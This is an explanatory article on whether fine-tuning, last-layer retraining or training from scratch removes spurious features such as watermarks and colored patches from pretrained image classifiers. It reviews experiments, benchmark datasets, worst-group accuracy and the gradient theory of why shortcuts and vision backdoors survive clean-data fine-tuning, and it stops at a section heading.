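# Fine-tuning and retraining as ways to remove spurious features from pretrained vision models

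## What is a spurious feature, and what would it mean to remove one?

An image classifier assigns a label, such as "horse" or "car", to a picture. Developers train a neural network to do this by adjusting its numerical weights until its answers match the labels on a set of training pictures. The network can come to rely on any property of the pictures that helps it match those labels, even one that has nothing to do with the task. A *spurious feature* is an image property that correlates with a label in the training data but does not determine it. When developers find that a trained network relies on one, they often train it further on a small set of better pictures instead of starting again. This further training is called fine-tuning or retraining.

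The standard example of a spurious feature is a copyright tag that a classifier used to recognize horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One used Fisher vectors, an older technique that doesn't involve a deep network, and the other was a pretrained deep network fine-tuned on the collection. Both scored very well on the test photographs. Heatmaps, which divide a classifier's output score among the pixels that produced it, showed that the deep network's score for "horse" came mostly from the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector classifier's score came from the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs have a copyright tag. Cutting out the tag weakened the "horse" decision considerably,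 and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

Removing the tag hardly affected the deep network, but the network recognized aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding that preprocessing adds at the borders to make every picture square. This flaw arose during fine-tuning.

### Spurious features, core features and shortcuts

The shape of the horse is a *core feature*, an image property that determines the label. The tag is an *artifact*, a spurious feature added to the image, like a watermark, a colored patch or a frame. A *shortcut* is a model's learned reliance on a spurious feature. It needs a separate term because a spurious feature in the data doesn't always lead a model to learn a shortcut. Both horse classifiers trained on the same tagged photographs, but only one learned to rely on the tag.

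Many authors call a shortcut a *Clever Hans strategy*, after a Berlin horse that was famous in the early 1900s for doing arithmetic. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) recounts how a 1907 investigation showed that Hans got the right answers by reading the examiner's body language. The paper distinguishes such artifacts from backdoors, which an attacker plants by adding a trigger to training pictures and changing their labels. A backdoor trigger overrides the valid evidence in a picture, whereas a Clever Hans artifact nearly always appears alongside valid evidence, so it influences the model less and is harder to detect.

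Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from Darmstadt, defines a correlation as spurious if it links the target to an input feature that whoever sets the task has not marked as relevant. The lake behind a bird is irrelevant if the task is to name the bird, but if the task is to name the habitat, the lake is relevant and the bird is not. The survey also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water, from those created by data collection, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on pictures of waterbirds.

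Other papers define spurious features differently. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), another survey, requires a spurious attribute to be non-predictive of the label. The Darmstadt survey objects to definitions of this kind because a spurious correlation can be perfect. In the skin images described below, for example, every lesion with a colored patch is benign. *Spurious Features Everywhere*, by Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, calls a feature "correlated" until a classifier learns it, and "harmful" once the feature alone triggers the label. Their example is the bird feeder, which is at least partly visible in about 30% of the hummingbird training pictures in ImageNet, a collection of some 1.2 million labeled photographs. Four ImageNet classifiers label a feeder with no bird near it as "hummingbird".

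Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, traced how researchers use the word "spurious" and found that they often judge a correlation by its practical effects, such as those on performance or fairness, as well as by whether it is causal. Deciding to remove a feature therefore always involves judging what the model is for.

### Three procedures called "retraining"

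The person who wants to correct a model is often not the person who trained it. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) describes what has become the usual situation, in which a third party supplies a pretrained model whose training data are unavailable or too large to inspect. The user has only a *refinement set*, a small labeled dataset for correcting the model after its original training. In the paper's experiments, this set has 700 pictures per class. One of the models tested can be downloaded with the PyTorch software library and was trained on ImageNet, where 43.8% of the "carton" pictures carry a watermark or web address. A user whose own carton pictures have no watermark will see accurate predictions and sensible heatmaps, and will have no reason to suspect a problem.

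What such a user can do next depends on which part of the network the training changes. Write φ(x) for the list of numbers that the network computes from a picture x just before its last step. These are its internal features. The final layer turns them into one score per label,

f(x) = Wφ(x) + b,

and the network outputs the label with the highest score. The word "retraining" covers three different operations on this formula.

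*Full fine-tuning* continues training from the pretrained weights and changes φ, W and b together. Linhardt and colleagues label this procedure "Retrain".

*Last-layer retraining* keeps φ fixed and refits W and b from scratch. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, called their version Deep Feature Reweighting. It fits a logistic regression on φ(x), which takes minutes on a single GPU, even for an ImageNet model. Linhardt and colleagues use ridge regression instead and call the method "Ridge" in their experiments.

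*Training from scratch* means training a new network on corrected data, starting from random weights. Anders and colleagues call it the most naive approach. Correcting the data by deleting every affected picture also removes any useful content in those pictures, and the original training may have been extremely expensive. A user without the training data cannot train from scratch.

An intermediate option is to freeze the early layers and train several of the later ones, so it helps to check which weights changed before comparing two results on "retraining".

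### The standard test datasets

Three image collections supply much of the evidence on these procedures.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the *Waterbirds* dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. The label is the type of bird, and the spurious feature is the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

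*CelebA hair color* consists of celebrity portraits, with blond or dark hair as the label and the person's gender as the spurious feature. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures.

The *ISIC* skin images come from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) uses a version with two labels, benign and malignant. Colored patches lie on the skin in about half of the 19,372 benign images and in none of the 2,282 malignant ones. Linhardt and colleagues use a version with eight diagnoses, where patches appear in 1.5% of the images of a single class, the melanocytic nevus, or common mole.

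The two ISIC versions pose different problems, so a result on one may not hold for the other. In the two-label version, Rieger and colleagues found that an ordinary network takes the patch as a sign that a lesion is benign, which risks the more dangerous error of calling a malignant lesion benign. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) still uses this version as a test case and includes fine-tuned models among the methods it compares.

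### Artifact-free and balanced refinement sets

Refinement sets come in two kinds, and papers do not always stress which one they use. The spurious feature never appears in an *artifact-free set*, and it appears equally often with every label in a *balanced set*. For the skin images, an artifact-free set contains benign and malignant lesions without patches, while a balanced set might have patches on half of the benign lesions and half of the malignant ones.

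A model that answers "benign" whenever it sees a patch makes mistakes on the balanced set, and training can correct them. The artifact-free set has no patches, so the shortcut causes no mistakes there for training to correct. Linhardt and colleagues used artifact-free sets, and on their ISIC task full fine-tuning left the shortcut practically unchanged. Kirichenko and colleagues used balanced sets, so it would be a mistake to compare the two results as if both had tested the same "retraining on clean data".

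Balanced sets are harder to obtain. Kirichenko and colleagues built theirs by keeping every picture from the rarest combination of label and spurious feature and reducing the other combinations to the same size. This requires a record of the spurious feature for each picture, and Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that such records rarely exist in practice. Sometimes one combination has no pictures at all. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) found patches in 8,349 of the 17,881 benign pictures in its download of ISIC, but in none of the malignant ones. To create the missing combination, the researchers pasted patches onto 60 malignant pictures for validation and 479 for testing.

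Artifact-free sets are also limited to features that can be absent from an image, such as a tag or a patch. Every photograph of a bird has some background. Kirichenko and colleagues came as close as possible to removing it by placing the Waterbirds birds on uniform grey.

### Clean, poisoned and worst-group accuracy

Plain test accuracy cannot reveal a shortcut if the test pictures have the same correlation as the training pictures. Delzer and Bender note that they often do, so researchers use more specific measures.

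*Clean accuracy* is accuracy on test images without the artifact. *Poisoned accuracy* is accuracy after the tester adds the artifact to test images of every class. Linhardt and colleagues compute both on otherwise identical images, so any gap between the two comes from the artifact or, occasionally, from the artifact covering something relevant. *Worst-group accuracy* doesn't require editing images. Sagawa and colleagues group the test images by combination of label and spurious feature, and report the lowest group accuracy.

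These numbers can differ greatly. Suppose a test set has 500 images of horses and 500 of cars, most of the horse images have a tag, and the classifier relies heavily on the tag.

| Group | Pictures | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse with tag | 450 | 450 | 100% |
| Horse without tag | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Car without tag | 490 | 480 | 98% |
| Car with tag | 10 | 1 | 10% |

The classifier gets 951 of 1,000 pictures right, so its average accuracy is 95.1%, but its worst-group accuracy is 10%. If horses and cars without tags keep the accuracies in the table, erasing the tag from every picture gives a clean accuracy of 69%. Pasting the tag onto every picture gives a poisoned accuracy of 55%. The gap is only 14 points because accuracy on cars falls from 98% to 10% while accuracy on horses rises from 40% to 100%, which partly cancels the fall. Linhardt and colleagues make the same caveat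 about their own measure. Poisoning every class is an extreme test but not the worst case, since the class that had the artifact in training receives it too.

Real models show the same pattern. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard network, ResNet-50, in the ordinary way and measured 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds but 60.0% in the worst group. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Worst-group accuracy also varied far more than average accuracy. With a strong penalty on large weights, ordinary training reached 95.7% on average on Waterbirds but only 21.3% in the worst group, and after a single pass through the data the figures were 93.8% and 6.7%. In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues reported 74.9% in the worst group for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 on the same task. An improvement over "the original model" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing that model's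 worst-group accuracy.

### Three degrees of removal

Suppose someone modifies a model and claims that the tag is gone. This claim can mean three things, which the formula for the scores helps to distinguish. Let δ = φ(picture with tag) − φ(picture without tag) be the change in the internal features when the tag is pasted onto a picture. The scores then change by Wδ.

The weakest claim is that *the output no longer follows the feature*, meaning that pasting the tag does not change the label, though it may still change the scores. Say a sharp photograph of a car scores 9 for "car" and 2 for "horse", and the tag adds 4 to "horse". The label remains "car", at 9 to 6. If a blurred car scores only 5 for "car" and the same 2 for "horse", the tag changes its label to "horse". A model can therefore pass on easy test pictures and fail on harder ones. Scores do add up in roughly this way in at least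 one real case. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the scores for a Waterbirds picture are close to the sum of the scores for its bird and for its background.

A stronger claim is that *the final layer no longer uses the feature*. In this case, Wδ is close to zero or raises all scores equally, even though δ is not close to zero. The network still detects the tag but gives it no weight in the decision.

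The strongest claim is that *the internal features no longer encode the tag*, so δ itself is close to zero. The usual check is a *linear probe*, a linear classifier trained on the internal features. If the probe can still tell tagged from untagged pictures, the features still encode the tag. The claim has to be about a specific layer, because the tag is present in the pixels and the earliest layers will nearly always encode it. Linhardt and colleagues found that pictures with and without the ISIC patch are easiest to tell apart in layers close to the input.

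A trained network can encode a feature without using it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks on pictures with an easy handwritten digit in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half. When the digit matched the label perfectly in training, the networks relied on it alone and scored 0% in the worst group, where the two halves disagree. Yet a linear probe could still identify the bottom image from the networks' internal features with high accuracy when it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, though much less well when it showed a car or truck. The unused information here was the core feature, but a spurious feature could also remain encoded without being used.

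Each stronger claim implies the weaker ones, but not the reverse. Poisoned accuracy tests only the weakest claim, so distinguishing a deleted shortcut from an unused one requires further tests. The choice of procedure also limits which claims can hold. Last-layer retraining leaves φ unchanged and can at best bring Wδ to zero, so the tag remains readable in the features. That may be good enough if the model is deployed as is, but it is less reassuring if someone later trains another final layer on the same features, using data where the tag again correlates with a label.

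## Does retraining on clean images remove a learned artifact?

Retraining on clean images sometimes removes a learned artifact, but the shortcut can also survive training on several hundred images per class. The main evidence is a 2023 experiment in which Linhardt and colleagues tested five correction methods on networks with a known shortcut, across six tasks. Every method used only artifact-free images.

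### The tasks and the test

One task uses MNIST, a standard dataset of small images of handwritten digits, to which the researchers added an artifact. The other five use artifacts already present in ISIC and ImageNet, two datasets in which Anders and colleagues had earlier analyzed such artifacts.

| Task | Network | Artifact | Class with the artifact in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (altered MNIST, 10 classes) | Small convolutional network | Three pixels in the top left corner | "8" |
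| Skin lesions (ISIC 2019, 8 classes) | VGG-16 | Colored patch | Melanocytic nevus |
| Carton or crate | ResNet-50 | Watermark and web address | Carton |
| Carton or envelope | ResNet-50 | Watermark and web address | Carton |
| Carton or packet | ResNet-50 | Watermark and web address | Carton |
| Mountain bike or bicycle built for two | VGG-16 | Gray frame | Mountain bike |

In each of the four ImageNet tasks, the network only has to choose between two classes. Linhardt and colleagues paired "carton" and "mountain bike" with the classes whose output probabilities were most similar, because a natural artifact is unlikely to make a network confuse classes that look very different.

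In the altered MNIST, 70% of the eights had the artifact. To imitate a user whose images happen to lack it, the researchers trained a second network that encodes each image as a few numbers, then split the dataset at a threshold on one of those numbers. Both sides of the split contained all ten digits, but only one contained marked eights, so the researchers took the refinement images from the other side. For the skin lesions and cartons, they separated out the marked images by hand. For the mountain bikes, they used a program that checked the border pixels for the gray frame.

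The refinement set had 700 images per class, with images repeated in classes that had too few. It contained only images that the original model classified correctly, because the scenario assumes a user who has checked the predictions and heatmaps and found nothing wrong. The original model therefore scores 100% on this set, so further training can only make its correct predictions more confident.

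The researchers then measured clean and poisoned accuracy, averaging over five runs. To keep the artifact from hiding anything useful, they pasted the watermark with a transparent background and shrank the bicycle pictures to fit inside the frame.

### What each method changes

The comparison includes the unmodified model, which the paper calls *Original*, and five corrected versions.

*Retrain* is full fine-tuning on the correct labels, with no penalty on the size of the weights.

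*Ridge* is last-layer retraining on the correct labels, with a penalty on large weights.

*RGEM* (response-guided exposure minimization) also replaces only the final layer, but it fits the new weights to the original model's scores instead of the labels, with a penalty on large weights. Along each of the main directions in which the refinement images' internal features vary, RGEM multiplies the old weight by s/(s + λ), where s is the features' average squared size along that direction and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the features have no component along a direction, s is zero and so is the new weight.

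The paper's own method, explanation-guided exposure minimization (*EGEM*), works in several layers and scales down neurons that are hardly active on the refinement images. A single neuron may respond both to the artifact and to something useful, so the paper also tests *PCA-EGEM*, which scales combinations of neurons that vary together and, like EGEM, doesn't fit new weights.

### Results by task

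On digits, the original model lost about 30% of its clean accuracy when the artifact appeared on every image. With all five methods, clean and poisoned accuracy both came within 4% of the original model's clean accuracy. EGEM and PCA-EGEM lost slightly more clean accuracy than the others but had almost no gap between clean and poisoned accuracy.

On skin lesion images, no method completely removed the effect of the colored patch. Retrain was the only method that raised clean accuracy, but it left poisoned accuracy virtually unchanged, so the gap between the two grew. PCA-EGEM maintained clean accuracy and was the only method to raise poisoned accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. A user without patched images could measure only clean accuracy and would probably choose Retrain.

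Results on these two tasks may differ partly because the artifacts are easiest to detect in different layers. In the digit network, the artifact is easiest to detect just before the final layer, where Ridge and RGEM can act. The skin patch is easiest to detect in early layers, and Linhardt and colleagues suggest that methods that change earlier layers may suit such cases better. But Retrain changes every layer and still made no difference to the patch, so being able to change the early layers is not enough.

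PCA-EGEM was the most robust method on the carton tasks except carton/envelope, where Retrain had the highest clean and poisoned accuracy. The researchers attribute PCA-EGEM's lower score there to the rule they used to set its pruning strength. They were surprised that the best strength differed between the three carton tasks, since all involve the same artifact. Their explanation is that crates, envelopes and packets lose important features at different pruning strengths. This makes it hard to predict from one task how a method will do on another, even with the same network and watermark.

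For mountain bikes, no method improved on the original model's accuracy on poisoned images. The frame had only a small effect on the original model, and the researchers suggest that the general loss of accuracy from each correction outweighed the benefit.

Linhardt and colleagues conclude that whether to correct a model depends on how much clean accuracy its user is willing to lose. The share of images with the artifact matters too. If the artifact is spread evenly over the classes, accuracy changes linearly from the clean value to the poisoned value as this share rises. A correction that lowers clean accuracy by 2 points and raises poisoned accuracy by 10 therefore raises overall accuracy only if more than a sixth of the images have the artifact. Even below that share, a hospital may prefer the corrected model if errors on the affected images are especially dangerous.

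The results also depend on the kind of artifact. In another MNIST experiment, with 50 refinement images per class and ten runs, Linhardt and colleagues tested other artifacts besides the three pixels. EGEM worked well on the pixels but lowered accuracy on all the others, while PCA-EGEM kept accuracy high for every artifact. The three pixels change the network's internal features in a more concentrated way than the other artifacts do, which may make them unusually easy to prune.

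### How many clean images are enough?

The researchers repeated the main comparison with 25, 50, 200, 500 and 700 refinement images per class. On MNIST, Retrain needed more than 200 images per class (more than 2,000 across the ten digits) to reach 90% poisoned accuracy. Every other method reached it with 25 per class (250 in total).

Fine-tuning on artifact-free images weakened the shortcut on MNIST when there were enough images, which rules out the simplest explanation for the failure on skin lesions, that such fine-tuning can never work. However, with 700 images per class instead of 25 and the same batch size, each pass through the data also includes 28 times as many weight updates. The experiment doesn't show whether Retrain benefited from the variety of the images or from the longer training.

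For PCA-EGEM, more images mostly helped to preserve clean accuracy, because the method prunes some useful features that a small set doesn't show. But extra images can also keep the method from removing the artifact. When Linhardt and colleagues used a milder pruning setting, poisoned accuracy suffered on the carton tasks, particularly carton/packet. They suspect that some clean images contain features resembling the watermark and activate the same parts of the network, so the method prunes those parts less.

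### New shortcuts from a small refinement set

Retraining can also add a shortcut. Linhardt and colleagues warn that refitting a model on a small set of images may teach it new spurious features. The network that recognized aeroplanes by their blue padding learned that shortcut during fine-tuning, although the cause was the preprocessing and not a shortage of images.

Small refinement sets are risky because an irrelevant property can be more common in one class by chance. If half of all images have a property such as a bright background, a two-class set with 25 images per class has about a 20% chance that the property is at least 20 percentage points more common in one class than in the other. With 700 images per class, the chance is practically zero. Images have a great many irrelevant properties, so a set of 50 will almost certainly contain several such coincidences.

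Retrain and Ridge both fit the labels, so they can learn to rely on chance correlations between image features and labels. EGEM and PCA-EGEM are less prone to this because their scaling factors do not depend on the labels. A larger set of clean images makes chance correlations less likely, but it does not help if all the images of one class come from the same camera or clinic.

Poisoned accuracy cannot detect a new shortcut of this kind because it measures only the response to the old artifact. Clean accuracy will reveal a new shortcut if the test images come from a different source than the refinement set, but it may miss one that is present in both sets.

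### Limits of the evidence

Retrain's failure on skin lesions is the most striking result, and the training settings may partly explain it. Linhardt and colleagues trained the original skin lesion model with a learning rate of 0.0001, which controls how far the weights move at each step. For Retrain they used 0.0000001, a thousand times smaller. On MNIST, where Retrain worked, they used the same learning rate as in the original training.

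The Adam optimizer moves each weight by about the learning rate at every step. If Retrain used batches of 64 images, as the original training did, then at Retrain's learning rate even 100 passes through the refinement set could move a weight by only roughly 0.0007, compared with about 0.36 in the original training. Retrain still raised clean accuracy, but the experiment doesn't show whether a higher learning rate would have weakened the shortcut or only damaged the model.

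The rule for when to stop training has a related weakness. For Retrain, the researchers chose the largest number of passes through the data, from 1 to 100, that kept accuracy on a held-out fifth of the refinement set within 5% of the original model's. This reasonably approximates what a user without marked images could do, but it doesn't measure reliance on the artifact. The rule is also very coarse for small sets. With 25 images for each of two classes, only ten images are held out, so one mistake lowers accuracy by 10 points and breaks the limit.

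The ImageNet results rest on few test images. ImageNet's official validation set has 50 images per class, and the researchers added a mirrored copy of each. The copies add little new information, so each task has about 100 independent test images, which gives a standard error of about 4 points at 80% accuracy. All five runs use the same ImageNet test images, so the variation between runs does not include this uncertainty. Small differences between methods on a single carton task therefore mean little. The skin lesion result is more reliable because each run used 1,000 randomly chosen test images and PCA-EGEM gained more than 10 points.

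The researchers pasted all the test artifacts into the images, using copies of one patch for the skin lesions. Real patches vary in color, size and position, and a model might respond to them more or less strongly. The tasks also leave out spurious features that belong to the scene, like the bird feeders that Neuhaus and colleagues studied. Feeders vary from picture to picture and have no fixed outline, so results for watermarks and frames may not carry over to them.

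Linhardt and colleagues conclude that leaving a feature out of the refinement images does not by itself remove it from the model, "given only a limited amount of samples". The MNIST results support that qualification. The skin lesion experiment does not show how many images would have been enough, or whether any number would have been.

### Later studies

The 2023 experiment does not appear to have been directly replicated as of October 2026, though it is hard to be certain. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) cites that experiment but pursues a different remedy. In their 2026 reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender reimplemented five correction methods, including last-layer retraining on balanced data, but they did not test EGEM or fine-tuning on artifact-free images.

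Delzer and Bender's study is relevant to the stopping rule. They deliberately used small datasets in which very few validation images broke the link between the label and the spurious feature, and found that this made choosing between models or settings unreliable. The problem is worse for a user with an artifact-free set, because none of the validation images can reveal the shortcut.

Removing the artifact from the training data works much better when the network has not yet learned it. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) tests a method that breaks training images into components, finds the ones that make up the artifact and subtracts them from each image. The researchers then trained a network from scratch on the cleaned images and tested it on images where the artifact was equally common in every class. For all three versions of the artifact,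 this network did better than one trained on the contaminated data and came close to one trained on data that had never contained the artifact.

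## Why do the weights for an absent feature stay as they were?

Training changes a weight according to how much it affects the error on the training images. If a feature never appears in those images, its weight has no effect on the error, so training doesn't change it. This would explain how the skin lesion network could train on hundreds of patch-free images and still respond to the patch almost as before. The argument is exact for simple linear classifiers but only approximate for deep networks.

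### A classifier with two inputs

Consider a classifier that separates horses (label 1) from cars (label 0) using two inputs. The core input x₁ is 1 for a horse shape and −1 for a car shape. The spurious input x₂ is 1 if the picture has a copyright tag and 0 if it doesn't. Logistic regression gives each input a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability of "horse":

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)).

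The usual training loss is −log p for a horse and −log(1 − p) for a car. Its derivative with respect to the weighted sum is p − y, where y is the label, so its gradient with respect to the weights is

(p − y)x.

Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of this gradient from the weights. The component for the spurious weight is (p − y)x₂, which is zero for every untagged picture, however wrong the prediction is.

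Suppose the original training produced the weights (1, 3), so that the tag counts three times as much as the shape. An untagged horse has inputs (1, 0), and its predicted probability of being a horse is p = 0.731. Its gradient is (−0.269, 0), so a gradient descent step raises the core weight and leaves the spurious weight at 3. An untagged car gives the same gradient. A tagged car has inputs (−1, 1), and the classifier misclassifies it as a horse with p = 0.881. Its gradient is (−0.881, 0.881), so one step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weights from (1, 3) to about (1.09, 2.91).

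Training on tagged cars alone would eventually push the spurious weight below zero and turn the tag into evidence for "car". A set with equal numbers of tagged horses and tagged cars avoids this, because their gradients on the spurious weight cancel exactly when that weight reaches zero.

Training on untagged pictures can still correct some of the classifier's answers, because it keeps raising the core weight. A tagged car gets the right label once the core weight passes 3, which takes about 19,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. Reaching 5 takes about 150,000 steps. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) shows that with losses of this kind the influence of the starting weights eventually fades, provided the training data can be separated perfectly. But the core weight grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, and the spurious weight stays at 3, so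 the tag can still mislead the classifier about a blurred car.

### Many features and few images

Real networks compute thousands of features, and an artifact usually changes many of them at once. Least-squares regression shows what happens in that case. For training inputs xᵢ with targets yᵢ, the gradient is proportional to

Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ.

This is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so every step moves the weights within the *span* of those inputs, the set of all their weighted sums. If training starts at w₀ and reaches a perfect fit, it ends at

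w = (I − P)w₀ + Pw\*,

where P projects onto the span and w\* is any set of weights that fits the data perfectly. The part of w₀ outside the span comes through unchanged. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, describe the end point as the perfect fit closest to w₀. It doesn't depend on the step size, or on whether each step uses all the images or a random batch.

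Suppose every clean image has equal values on two features, so that all the inputs are multiples of (1, 1). The weights start at (1, 3), and the target for (1, 1) is 2. Gradient descent lowers both weights equally and ends at (0, 2). Both weights have changed, but an artifact that shifts the features by δ = (−1, 1) still adds 2 to the score, as it did before training. In general, training cannot change the artifact's effect on the score if δ is perpendicular to every training input. If δ has a component in the span of the training inputs, training can change that component's effect.

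Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning*, applied the same algebra to a different problem, removing the influence of particular training examples from a model, for instance after a person asks for their data to be deleted. They proved that in a linear model with more features than examples, fine-tuning on the remaining data leaves the weights unchanged, because the original model already fits those data perfectly and every gradient is therefore zero. This holds even when the deleted and remaining examples share features.

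The experiment by Linhardt and colleagues closely parallels the proof, because their refinement sets contained only images that the original model classified correctly. Their networks' errors were small rather than zero, since a correct answer with probability 0.9 still leaves an error of 0.1.

Ding and colleagues also tried to make a deep network forget one class of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained from scratch without that class misclassified all of its images, while the fine-tuned network misclassified only 8.4% of them. The two networks had almost the same accuracy on the test images, at 94.8% and 94.4%.

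### Starting again from zero

Ridge regression minimizes the squared error plus a penalty λ‖w‖² on the size of the weights. A weight in a direction that no training image contains adds to the penalty without reducing the error, so its best value is zero. Suppose there is one training image, (1, 0), with a target of 2. Fine-tuning from the weights (1, 3) ends at (2, 3), so the model still responds to the tag. Ridge regression gives (2/(1 + λ), 0), so its model ignores the tag.

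Training from zero gives unseen directions no weight, even without the penalty. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) shows that gradient descent never leaves the span of the training data if it starts there, and that the only perfect fit inside the span is the one with the smallest weights. Zero is inside the span, so weights trained from zero stay inside it. Fine-tuning keeps the shortcut because it starts from pretrained weights that already use it.

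The Ridge method in Linhardt and colleagues' experiment fits a new last layer in this way. In the carton tasks, two classes of 700 images each can span at most 1,400 of the 2,048 dimensions of ResNet-50's final features. The new layer therefore has zero weight along at least 648 directions that the old layer may have used. This removes the watermark's influence only if the watermark acts mainly along those directions. Clean images of cartons with printed text may well change the features in similar ways to the watermark, and Ridge then sets the weights for those changes to best fit the labels.

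### How little weight decay does

Many training programs include *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, including weights with no gradient. This shrinkage can be too slow to erase an unused shortcut. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 0.0001, each step multiplies the weight by 1 − 0.001 × 0.0001, or 0.9999999. After 10,000 steps, a spurious weight of 3 has shrunk to 2.997, which is 99.9% of its original value.

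| Learning rate | Decay | Left after 10,000 steps | Steps to halve the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 99.9% | 6.9 million |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 90.5% | 69,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 90.5% | 69,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | under 0.01% | 690 |

For least squares, weight decay is the ridge regression penalty, so training for long enough would reach the ridge solution from any starting point. Fine-tuning usually stops long before that. The settings in the last row would erase the spurious weight quickly, but they also shrink every weight that the refinement images support only weakly, which lowers clean accuracy somewhat.

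### Silent units in deep networks

Many image networks consist of ReLU units, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose one unit responds only to colored patches, so its output is zero on every clean image. The gradient on each outgoing weight is proportional to that output, so it is zero too. The gradient on each incoming weight is also zero, because it is proportional to the unit's slope, which is zero when the unit is inactive. Fine-tuning on clean images therefore changes neither set of weights, and the patch detector remains connected.

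Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg made this argument about the backdoors that attackers plant in *Fine-Pruning* (2018). In face and speech recognition networks, they found units that were inactive on clean inputs but active on inputs with the trigger. They also built a second version of each attack, which forced the backdoor into units that clean inputs also activate. If a backdoor survives because its units are inactive on clean inputs, fine-tuning should work better on the second version. The table shows how often the trigger succeeded before and after fine-tuning on clean data.

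| Network | Backdoor in mostly separate units | Backdoor in shared units |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 99.1% → 92.1% | 89.9% → 41.9% |
| Speech | 77.0% → 43.5% | 78.0% → 52.0% |
| Faces | 100% → 0% | 99.8% → 0% |

Only the traffic sign network fits the prediction. The speech backdoor survived slightly better in shared units, and fine-tuning removed the face backdoor completely in both versions. That removal should not happen if the units that carry the backdoor get no gradient. Silent units are probably part of the explanation, but these results show that a deep network can lose a backdoor in other ways.

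Fine-tuning can also fail when clean images are plentiful. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) tested fine-tuning on all the available clean images against four attacks. As the weights moved from their original to their fine-tuned values, the error on clean images fell steadily, but the backdoor kept working. *BAN* (2024) gives the same explanation as Liu and colleagues, that clean data do not activate the backdoor. It adds noise to the units during fine-tuning so that the backdoor affects the error. Backdoors are stronger than natural artifacts, so the numbers may not carry over to watermarks, but the gradients follow the same rule.

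Even active units may change little when the network already classifies the training images correctly and confidently. With cross-entropy loss, every gradient contains the factor p − y, the predicted probability minus the label, so an image classified correctly with 99.9% confidence produces roughly a hundredth of the gradient of one at 90%.

### A proof for two layers

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, proved a version of the result for a network with two linear layers, f(x) = v·Bx. The matrix B computes the features, and v combines them into an output. With the training images as the rows of X and the targets in Y, the gradient of the squared error with respect to B is

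2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX.

Let u be a direction perpendicular to every training image. Then Xu = 0, so gradient updates never change Bu, the features that the network computes for u.

The network's output for u is v·Bu, so it can still change because training also changes v. For example, a network with a single feature, v = 1 and B = (1, 3) starts with the same scores as the weights (1, 3). Training it on the clean image (1, 0) with a target of 2, in very small steps, raises v and the first entry of B together until both equal √2. The second entry of B is still 3, but the tag now adds 3√2, or about 4.2, to the score, up from 3. With a target of 0.5, training would instead reduce the tag's effect to about 2.1.

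Kumar and colleagues wanted to protect useful features. They studied a pretrained B with a new, randomly initialized v, a common setup for adapting a network to a new task. Training fits v to the changed features of the training images, so v works badly on images whose features have changed less. Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the error for data outside the training span. The bound holds throughout training, so stopping early does not avoid the problem. It is higher when v starts further from its ideal value, but weak or uninformative if the pretrained features are poor. The theorem assumes infinitely small training steps.

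Across ten image test sets that differed from the training data, fine-tuning averaged 59.3% accuracy, while training a new last layer on fixed features averaged 66.2%. This agrees with the theory, but a direct measurement of the features agrees less well. Kumar and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on some kinds of animal, such as black bears and sloth bears, and tested it on related ones, such as brown bears and polar bears. Fine-tuning moved the features of images similar to the training data by 0.0188 on average, and the features of the unfamiliar animals by 0.0167, almost 90% as far. Polar bears resemble black bears, so their features should move somewhat even under the theory. Still, the measurement gives little reason to think that fine-tuning leaves any part of a real network completely unchanged.

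The paper's remedy is to fit a new last layer first, then fine-tune the whole network. With this method, the features moved only about 0.001, because the errors were already small when full training began. Such a small change is a disadvantage when the goal is to erase a spurious feature from the internal features.

### Where the argument weakens

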